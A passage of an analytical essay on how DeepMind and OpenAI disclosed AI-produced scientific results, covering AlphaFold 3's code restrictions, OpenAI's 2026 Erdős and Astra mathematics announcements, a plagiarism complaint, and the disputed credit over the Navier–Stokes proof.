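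Part of the gap was probably due to peer review, which often takes half a year or more at *Nature*. But that doesn't explain the lack of a preprint. DeepMind posted one in February 2025 for AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem at the same Olympiad. AlphaProof's training method was likely to be useful for other kinds of reasoning, which OpenAI was also working on, so DeepMind had an obvious reason not to disclose it. That motive is only an inference, and a team busy with the next model might have been just as slow.

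### When a company may keep its code

DeepMind spent a lot of money on AlphaFold 3 and is entitled to try to earn it back. Wankowicz and colleagues agree that "companies have the right to capitalize on their innovations". They object to a company doing so while also using a paper in *Nature* to gain the credit that Merton saw as the reward for sharing findings. Under patent law, inventors similarly get a temporary monopoly in exchange for explaining the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. DeepMind did give something in return, because its pseudocode partly meets that standard, although experts need months to rebuild the model from it.

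The risk of commercial harm also justifies some kinds of secrecy less well than others. Letting three referees run the program in confidence would have done Isomorphic almost no harm. A bigger allowance on the website, or a version of the program that people could run without reading its code, would have let outsiders test the claims about drugs while revealing little about how it worked. Free code for academics helps rivals more, since they can study it even if the licence forbids them to use it. Free weights for everybody would have given Isomorphic's competitors the same tool. A drug company can reasonably refuse to release the weights to everybody, but DeepMind at first refused all of these steps. The arrangement it settled on in November would have protected most of Isomorphic's interests if it had been adopted in May.

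Commercial interest explains DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 better than biosecurity does, though DeepMind may have cared about both. Biosecurity could justify more caution than money can, because a mistake might kill people, but the restrictions were poorly suited to preventing misuse. A referee at a cancer centre was unlikely to use the program to make poisons, and the eventual licence distinguishes academics from companies, although a company would be no more likely than a university to misuse it. The website's limited list of molecules fits the biosecurity explanation best, since it would have stopped someone from testing poisons. But it also stopped everyone from testing drugs, which was Isomorphic's business.

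Early notice is useful. If the choice was between a paper without code in May and a paper with code in November, publishing in May gave biologists six months' use of a limited website and gave other groups a description from which they could start rebuilding the program. People also learned from the AlphaProof announcement that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could get a machine to a silver medal, which helps them decide what to try. But these benefits come from the announcement and the description of the method, so they would have been the same if DeepMind had posted a preprint and waited for *Nature*'s approval until a referee could run the program.

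ASBMB's opinion piece recommended that. *Nature*'s editors could answer that a company that doesn't need the journal might then never come back with the code, leaving biologists with a preprint that no referee had examined. That is a real risk, because a journal has little power over Google. But the letter's signatories had even less, and DeepMind changed its mind in response to their letter. It needs structural biologists to use its tools, cite its papers and work for it. In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, the version whose code anyone could download.

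## OpenAI's open-problem results of May and August 2026

OpenAI announced its mathematical results of May and August 2026 on its own website, so it decided how much checking they needed, whereas Google DeepMind had to satisfy *Nature*'s referees. In May, OpenAI brought in nine outside mathematicians to examine a disproof of one of Paul Erdős's favourite conjectures. In August, it released ten more results with Lean proofs, and within a week a mathematician accused it of research misconduct.

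### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2n pairs, since each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair uses two points. But each point in that grid also has 12 others at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows slanted steps as well as straight ones, so shrinking the grid by a factor of five gives about 6n pairs. Doing the same with distance 65 gives about 18n. The number of pairs per point can grow without limit in this way, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

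OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University showed that 0.014 works. The factor n^0.014 is small, reaching 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but Erdős's question was about growth as n increases without limit.

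Each point of a square grid can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems that contain many more numbers of length 1. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Sawin explains why people had missed this. The natural approach is to choose one system and take more and more points from it. That gives only Erdős's old bound whichever system one chooses, so the choice seems not to matter. The model instead kept the numbers below a fixed size and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Number theorists had already proved that suitable sequences exist.

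### What OpenAI published in May

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) published a blog post, the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning and the paper by Alon and colleagues. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, pointed out that the proof lists no human authors, only OpenAI.

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had run the literature searches behind the Erdős posts of October 2025, asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the argument because he knew the number theory it used. Litt soon convinced himself that it was right. The nine mathematicians then produced a shorter and somewhat more general version. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes their paper as "solicited by OpenAI", so the company chose its own referees, though they were people with reputations to lose, including Thomas Bloom,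 who had publicly contradicted an OpenAI executive in October. The paper's acknowledgements list universities, public funders and charities and mention no payment from OpenAI.

Nobody needs to rely on their word any longer. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes only two older theorems. A separate Lean version, about twice as long, assumes the same two.

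The outside mathematicians also supported most of what OpenAI wrote about the result's importance. OpenAI called the result a breakthrough and said it was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Noga Alon thought that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had spent time on the problem.

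Gowers and Bloom also had reservations. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the result had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. OpenAI quoted that passage in its post but left out his next paragraph, where he wrote that some people in the field might be disappointed by how little they had learned. This was mildly selective, though OpenAI linked to his full remarks.

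OpenAI went furthest beyond the evidence at the end of the post, where it wrote that AI was "about to start taking a very serious role in the creative parts of research". This was a forecast about all of science, and one geometry proof, however good, could support only a small part of it.

### What it left out

OpenAI said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not say how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. It did not name the model, explain its training or give its running cost. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, complained the next day that "we have a numerator but not a denominator" (Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). By late June OpenAI's post included figures on how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing. Those figures are useful,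 but they cover only a problem OpenAI already knew its model could solve.

Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, had made a similar point in the paper OpenAI commissioned. She warned that the result did not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. Nobody had given the group a reason to look for a counterexample, but she believed they would have found one themselves if they had spent as long looking as they had spent reading the model's.

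Wood also complained that the model's paper did not properly cite several closely related ideas in earlier work. She wrote that readers would assume a human author had not known about them, but that a language model has in some sense read everything. Alon and colleagues supplied the missing history, crediting among others Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, whose work on sequences of number systems the model had probably used. Victor Wang, another of the nine, asked whether those three had ever imagined that an AI might use their papers to get a headline result with large financial consequences.

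Marcus also published an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that the exercise might be "more about marketing the power of their new model" than about advancing mathematics. Newport made an important factual error when he wrote that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewritten it as a proof. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the exposition. Newport also doubted that the announcement was good business, because academic mathematics is a small market, but a famous proof can impress customers in other fields.

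### The share offering

On the same Wednesday, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for an IPO. Bloomberg and Reuters soon reported this too, according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO within days (Report)*. Echo Wang of Reuters wrote that the company hoped to list as early as September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) said it might file that Friday, though the timing was uncertain.

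All of this came from unnamed people. Isaac and Metz's *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public* cites two people who were not authorised to speak. OpenAI announced nothing about its shares that day and told reporters only that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options". The documented coincidence is therefore between OpenAI's mathematical announcement and a leaked financial story. Ars Technica's *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026), which covered the Leiden Declaration, drew attention to the coincidence two weeks later.

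On 8 June, 19 days after the mathematical announcement, OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) named the same two banks as the leaks had, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. At the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might delay because Sam Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman gave a different reason in September, when he ruled out an offering in 2026. According to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), he thought it would come at an "ill-advised moment", given the work that safety and alignment required.

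| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finances | OpenAI's mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | Completes $122 billion funding round | |
| About 9 May | | Outside mathematicians are probably at work on the proof |
| 18 May | Defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit | |
| 20 May | Newspapers report that it will file for an IPO within weeks | Announces the unit distance result |
| 8 June | Confirms that it has filed confidentially | |
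| 29 June | Reports of a possible delay to 2027 | |
| 1 August | | Announces ten more results |
| Early September | | Launches GPT-6 Astra and promotes its mathematical results |
| 12 September | Altman rules out an IPO in 2026 | |
| 1 December | Reports put the IPO in the first half of 2027 | |

The evidence for the 9 May entry is slight. Alon and colleagues cite Bloom's web page on the problem and give 9 May as the date they consulted it. If they were writing by then, OpenAI had the proof at least 11 days before announcing it, which would have left time both to check it honestly and to choose an announcement date.

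### What a shared date can prove

An example with invented numbers shows how much the coincidence should change a reader's estimate that OpenAI timed the announcement for investors. Suppose OpenAI could have announced the proof on any of 15 working days, and that five of them, including 20 May, would have suited a company trying to impress investors. The chance of it picking 20 May was one in five if it chose the date for investors and one in 15 if it chose the date for other reasons, so the coincidence triples the odds of investor timing. A reader who had put the chance of investor timing at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

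Even that is generous, because it assumes OpenAI knew when the story would appear. If a banker or an investor talked to the *Journal* without OpenAI's knowledge, the company could not have aimed for that day, and the coincidence proves almost nothing. Someone who wanted the offering to succeed could also have told reporters about it because they knew good news was coming.

The leak has an explanation unrelated to mathematics. Two days earlier, a judge and jury had rejected Musk's lawsuit, which sought to unravel OpenAI's for-profit company. The Manila Times' *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO* (2026) quotes an executive at IPOX, a firm that follows new listings, who thought the verdict had removed a major obstacle and given OpenAI the confidence to move faster. The announcement of the proof may also have had a separate cause. Google had held its annual developer conference the day before, and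 AI companies like to respond to one another's news. So much happened that week, including SpaceX's IPO filing on the 20th, that almost any date in it would have seemed significant to someone.

A company that wanted to use the proof to sell shares would also have done better to announce it closer to a roadshow, so that it was fresher in investors' minds. In May, a roadshow was still months away at the earliest. American securities law gives companies another reason for caution, because it restricts promoting an offering before the public filing, though it allows ordinary business news.

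Documents could settle the question. Messages about the date between OpenAI's researchers and its finance staff or bankers would be strong evidence, particularly if they showed that the company moved the date after its filing plans changed. The nine mathematicians may also know something, since OpenAI presumably told them how long to keep the result quiet. The suspicion would largely disappear if OpenAI gave them the date before anyone could have predicted the leak, but it would grow if the company held back a finished paper for a week without explanation. Without such records, one could compare the dates of all OpenAI's scientific announcements with those of its funding rounds and filings, although many would coincide by chance because the company is nearly always raising money.

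OpenAI's August announcement is some evidence that it did not time the May announcement for investors. The August announcement was an even bigger mathematical one, and OpenAI made it on a Saturday, a month after the press had reported that the IPO might slip to 2027, so the company evidently wanted this kind of publicity even without an imminent offering.

### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August OpenAI announced new results on ten problems, all from an internal version of Astra, which it described as its next major model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released 249 pages of manuscripts, the model's accounts of its own reasoning and Lean proofs of all ten results. The Lean files contained no "sorry", the word users type to skip a step they have not proved. OpenAI released more material for checking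 these proofs than it had in May.

The results covered a wide range of subjects. One determined the largest possible volume of a certain kind of convex shape in every dimension. Another showed that a basic problem about grids of points in many dimensions is hard to solve even approximately. That problem matters for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Specialists took the results seriously. Henry Yuen had spent years as a graduate student on one of the ten, a question about whether playing many copies of a quantum game at once makes it much harder to win them all. His reaction in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) began with "Wow" but was mixed.

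This time OpenAI also gave a cost, writing in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates customers paid for an existing model. Scientific American read this as the total for all ten problems. Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each, which would make the total roughly $20,000. Scientific American's reading is more natural, but the sentence needed a few more words to rule out the other.

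On either reading the figure leaves out failures, as Willison noticed. If ten successes and 90 failures cost $200 each, the total bill was $20,000 and the success rate was 10 per cent. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" but didn't say how many results it had selected from. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* did report that Astra could not solve the Millennium Prize Problems, but failing at the most famous problems in mathematics is no embarrassment. Epoch AI recommends fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every outcome. This is sound advice, although Epoch AI has an interest in it because it runs tests of that kind.

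The commercial purpose of the August announcement is easier to establish than that of the May one because it appears in OpenAI's own text. The post opened with an offer of free ChatGPT access for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, named a forthcoming product, and stated what the discoveries would cost at the rates customers pay. When GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, OpenAI again promoted the model's results on decades-old problems, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Advertising a product's real achievements is legitimate, provided the company describes them accurately.

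### The charge of research misconduct

OpenAI wrote in August that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians disputed this for two of the results and also complained about missing credit. The two complaints differ more than the headline of Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* suggests. The article quotes only one expert using the words "research misconduct", Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University.

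Miller's complaint concerns sphere packing, the problem of how tightly equal-sized balls can fill a space, in this case one with very many dimensions. Astra improved the best known limit. Miller recognised the proof's central argument as one he and Henry Cohn had published in 2016, and he told Scientific American that OpenAI was ignoring earlier authors "in a deliberate way". In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* he wrote that a simple Google search had returned the 2016 paper as its first hit. An hour later OpenAI's new posting ranked above it. He suggested there that OpenAI had been careless, or that its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer trace an idea to its source. He hoped it was the latter, but he also raised the company's financial incentives.

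Under US government policy on federally funded research, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and plagiarism includes using another person's ideas without appropriate credit. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count. If Miller is right about the argument, his charge fits the definition of plagiarism, but it would amount to misconduct only if OpenAI acted at least recklessly.

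Deliberate plagiarism remains an allegation, and the paper's references are the best evidence on it. According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post very hostile to OpenAI, the paper cites Cohn and Miller only once, for a preliminary step. OpenAI therefore cannot claim that it didn't know of their work, but someone trying to hide a source would be unlikely to direct specialists to it. Most likely the model reused the argument without attributing it, and the people who prepared the manuscript didn't compare the two papers closely enough. Since Wood had warned of exactly this problem ten weeks earlier, one could reasonably call that failure reckless.

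The other complaint concerns group theory. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate every finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. Nobody had known whether all groups were sofic until Astra constructed one that is not. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest announced on 4 August that the proof relied on two central results by Gábor Kun, a researcher at the institute, one of which was joint work with Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology.

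OpenAI's paper cited both in its summary of the result, so it credited earlier work better than the publicity did. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and he blamed a "big PR machine". Most readers would take OpenAI's phrase "no progress on the main result" to mean that the subject had been stuck, but Kun and Thom's joint 2019 paper supplied a large part of what Astra needed. One could defend the phrase because nobody had previously found a non-sofic group. Still, someone at the company knew enough to cite the 2019 paper, so whoever wrote the announcement could have learned of the earlier progress.

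OpenAI changed the sentence after the complaints. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company also promised small updates to the paper that week. Miller had not accused OpenAI of getting the mathematics wrong, so the reply did not directly address his complaint.

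The question of authorship makes such complaints harder to resolve. OpenAI reasonably argued in its announcement that putting human names on machine-generated proofs would be dishonest, but a named author also has to answer for the references. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and accepted responsibility for their correctness, but no particular person accepted responsibility for their account of earlier work. A university would have had a procedure for investigating if Miller had accused one of its professors, but he had no comparable body to approach about OpenAI.

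Thom at first praised the non-sofic proof as "creative and at the same time elementary". In September he raised the possibility that his private ChatGPT sessions had been used to train the model. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports OpenAI's answer that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work in question and that it had accessed no specific user data. Thom considers this misleading. The answer would rule out someone reading his chats, but it leaves open whether they entered the training data along with millions of others. Nobody has shown that they did, and only OpenAI could check.

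### Convenient timing and careless credit

Like the August manuscripts, the model's May paper used earlier ideas without citing them properly. It caused no scandal because nine mathematicians had supplied the history of those ideas by the time the public saw the result. OpenAI wrote of the August manuscripts that it hoped mathematicians would "place them in context", which left that work until after newspapers had reported the claim. The critics never disputed the part that Lean had checked.

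The August failure also did more harm, even on the worst assumption about May, that OpenAI chose the 20th to please investors. Investors would still have learned something true about the model, from a post that linked to an expert account of its limits, and the general public could not yet buy the shares. Mathematicians could use the method immediately, and The Decoder reports that some had adapted it to disprove another major conjecture within a week. Waiting for a date with less financial news would have delayed that work and protected almost nobody. The false impression in August harmed Miller, Cohn, Kun and Thom by crediting a product with their ideas.

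That credit matters to people's careers, although the damage here was partly reversible. The specialists objected quickly and then returned to their research. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, lists a paper on non-sofic groups by Fournier-Facio from 14 August and another by Kun and Thom from 20 August.

OpenAI could fairly say that it can't assemble nine eminent mathematicians to check every result. Wang observed that the May check went smoothly partly because the argument took only a few pages, and the August manuscripts ran to 249. But OpenAI could have sent each manuscript to the living mathematicians whose papers it mainly cited and asked whether it described their contributions correctly. The references included Miller, Kun and Thom.

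## The Navier–Stokes announcement of September 2026

Before publishing its next major result, OpenAI spoke to a mathematician working on almost the same problem. On Sunday 6 September 2026, two of its staff had two calls with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been studying the equations of fluid motion with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The calls went badly, and late the next night Buckmaster published a four-page account of them. About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

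### The four official versions of the problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and the left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid moving with the flow. On the right, ν∆u is the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. The term −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low, and f is any external force, such as gravity. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

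Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer described the fluid properly. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but not that they always stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official statement, under which a proof of any one of four claims would solve the problem.

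| Version | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What a proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | Space in which the flow repeats, like wallpaper | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed, if smooth | Some smooth starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |
| D | Space in which the flow repeats | Allowed, if smooth | The same |

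A and C could both be true, because A concerns a fluid with no external force, while C allows one.

An outside force f makes a blowup easier to construct. One can take any flow of constant density, including one that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the f that would produce it. Usually that f becomes infinite too, which C and D rule out.

The toy equation dv/dt = v² + f, in which a single number v replaces the flow and f is the force, shows what is needed instead. If v = 1/(1 − t)², then at t = 0.9 dv/dt is 2,000 and v² is 10,000, so f has to be −8,000, and its size grows without limit as t approaches 1. If v = 1/(1 − t), both dv/dt and v² are 100 at t = 0.9. They are equal at every other moment too, so v blows up although f is always zero. Proving C requires finding a three-dimensional flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the leftover force stays smooth.

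### What OpenAI proved

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof in which a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, forming a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. The vortex's core shrinks and speeds up without limit, but the total energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D of the prize problem. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September 2026, then wrote a version of the proof in Lean.

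The theorem is correct, and it answers the question the Clay Institute asked. The institute has not awarded the prize, and its rules do not yet allow it to. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass after publication. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend to claim the money.

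Mathematicians learned less about fluids from the result than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force, but most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blowup disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method cannot settle the unforced problem. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid who helped to develop the approach, replied that every fluid we know of is under some external force. That is true, but the force in OpenAI's proof is so contrived that nothing like it could occur in nature.

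OpenAI's announcement mentioned the force and named C and D, so it would not have misled an expert. But it never said the unforced problem was still open. It opened by saying that fluid motion can develop a singularity and that the question had stood for roughly 90 years, and mentioned the force only later. The company's post on X left out the force. This is implicit hype, but a mild case, because Fefferman's statement had allowed a force for 26 years. Whoever wrote the announcement knew the distinction mattered, because the same page carefully separates the forced and unforced versions of the Euler problem.

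### From the first result to the announcement

Buckmaster's statement and OpenAI's announcement agree on most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations and a related system | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean, then begin rewriting it for human readers | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
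| 1 September | | Hears that someone has resolved two Millennium problems, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | The mathematician replies the same day, asking for details |
| 4 September | Buckmaster puts off a meeting until the following week | Asks to meet that day |
| 5 September | | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
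| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI twice and declines two proposals | Finishes the Lean check and proposes ways to release the results |
| 7 September | Release three papers, with Lean proofs, just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof |

The rumour was wrong in almost every detail. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, spent a weekend trying to trace it and wrote that none of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a compilation of public posts, includes his account and a post by Andrew Curran, who writes about AI. Curran guessed that Anthropic's model Claude had solved Navier–Stokes and that the company would announce it "before the IPO". His post drew 3.4 million views, but he later said he had no independent information. Anthropic had no such result, and Buckmaster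 described his work with Alpöge as a private collaboration that involved neither of their employers.

Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI began the effort because of rumours about Anthropic's models, adding that "we were curious if ours could do it too". Rivalry is therefore a documented motive. Financial motives can only be inferred: OpenAI was launching GPT-6 Astra and starting to look for new investment that month, and it wrote that the world should know "what to expect from upcoming models". But unlike the rumours, fundraising doesn't explain why the effort started on 1 September.

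OpenAI's account also leaves out some of the early contact. OpenAI says it contacted the pair after completing the project and the Lean check on 6 September. Buckmaster says he wrote to OpenAI on the 3rd, and its mathematician replied that details of his work would be useful "to avoid competing here". In the reply as Buckmaster quotes it, the mathematician did not mention that OpenAI's agents had been working on the Millennium problems for two days. Perhaps he didn't know, and the word "competing" was a hint. But someone who asks a possible rival for unpublished details ought to say plainly that he is competing.

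### Ten thousand agents and a few people

OpenAI first gave separate groups of agents different versions of each problem, including all four versions of Navier–Stokes, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of its targets, moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and showed them the Euler proof. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

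The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". In August the company had advertised ten results at roughly $2,000. OpenAI spent more on the Navier–Stokes proof than the prize was worth and did not intend to claim the prize, so it must have expected some other return, such as a test of a new model or publicity. The post on X had 73.2 million views when Popular AI reproduced it.

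OpenAI reported its failures better than it had in May or August. It said it had tried every open Millennium problem and gave totals for the whole effort, about 300 billion tokens. Readers could therefore see that more than half of the computing went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI did not name the "few other high-impact problems" it also tried.

The two sides disagree about how much people contributed to the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, first told Alpöge in a text message that a model had produced it "with very little human input". Buckmaster says OpenAI's staff showed him a prompt on the first call and told him the model had received only the problem statement. As the conversation went on, Bubeck's colleagues sent in corrections, and it emerged that a whole team had been involved, had started the model on easier problems and had used Codex,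 OpenAI's coding tool, to write the prompt.

OpenAI's own announcement largely supports Buckmaster on this. The company's staff chose the problems, moved the agents between them, encouraged different approaches and replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof. Bubeck later said that nobody on the team had research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. The agents probably found the mathematical ideas with little help, but people steered the project for four days, so "very little human input" was a poor description of it.

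### Who deserves the credit

Despite the dispute, there is little doubt about who proved each result first. Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth force, and OpenAI acknowledged this. OpenAI was first to prove C and D for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, in which friction is weaker, but they had not finished checking it.

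Much of the credit for the underlying idea belongs to Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their method, which Martínez-Zoroa began developing in his 2021 dissertation. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations with its own smooth force, and combine them to produce a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge made the combined force smooth for Euler, and OpenAI's agents produced a singularity with a smooth force for Navier–Stokes.

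Most specialists had been working on the problem differently, by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then proving that the errors were too small to matter. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa was happy for Buckmaster but told Quanta, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves." According to Stuff (2026), the American Mathematical Society described OpenAI's contribution as "the final steps".

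OpenAI discusses Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's research in its 166-page paper but does not name them in the announcement, which refers only to "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers". Five weeks earlier, the company had also cited Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom in a paper and left them out of the publicity. One sentence would have been enough to credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster had already credited them near the start of his statement.

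The paper lists OpenAI as its only author. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this makes it impossible to tell who chose the strategy, who directed the agents and which steps the agents took alone. The announcement answers some of these questions, but readers of the paper should not have to look there for the answers.

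### Two accounts of the calls

Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him two options on 6 September. In the first, he and Alpöge could post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In the second, after the Euler result was posted, Buckmaster alone could write the paper presenting the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic.

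Bubeck replied on X on 8 September, as reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He says they were discussing options, including a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, when he remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. But the second arrangement Buckmaster describes concerned OpenAI's proof, so his denial doesn't contradict it. In both accounts, Bubeck did not want Alpöge's name on the Navier–Stokes paper.

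He gave two reasons. He thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work, and he wanted to give the pair access to the internal model but did not know how to do that for someone at a rival company. The second is a fair reason to keep Alpöge away from the model but a poor one to keep him off a paper, because he could help explain a finished proof without access to the model that found it. The offer to Buckmaster was also odd. He had not found the Navier–Stokes proof or even seen it, so his name would have lent OpenAI's result the authority of a specialist. He would have earned some credit by rewriting the proof, but Alpöge could have done the same.

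Bubeck also says the pair admitted to using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, which made it hard for him to treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster's statement lists Claude among their tools but doesn't say whether they used an unreleased version. If they did, they should have said so. Access to a private model would not have made the collaboration an Anthropic project, but it would have been a substantial contribution from a company that was about to sell shares.

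Alpöge was on neither call. In a public reply on 8 September, he wrote that he had heard "the loud convo in the hallway", including an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. Nobody else has confirmed the offer. He said he would have been happy to collaborate and did not care about being an author of that step. He described his part as "mostly me and claude having a good time" rather than anything institutional. eChai Ventures' chronology contains posts by Alpöge and one of his colleagues but no statement from Anthropic as a company.

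Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as it had proposed. He says the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" and that, when he asked what this meant, the speaker answered that he didn't have to be nice if Buckmaster didn't want him to be. Bubeck admits asking why anyone would risk their career, but says he was responding to "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew the remark at once. He apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" and, according to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, called it "the opposite of what I was trying to convey". Altman wrote that Bubeck and everyone else had acted with integrity and generosity throughout.

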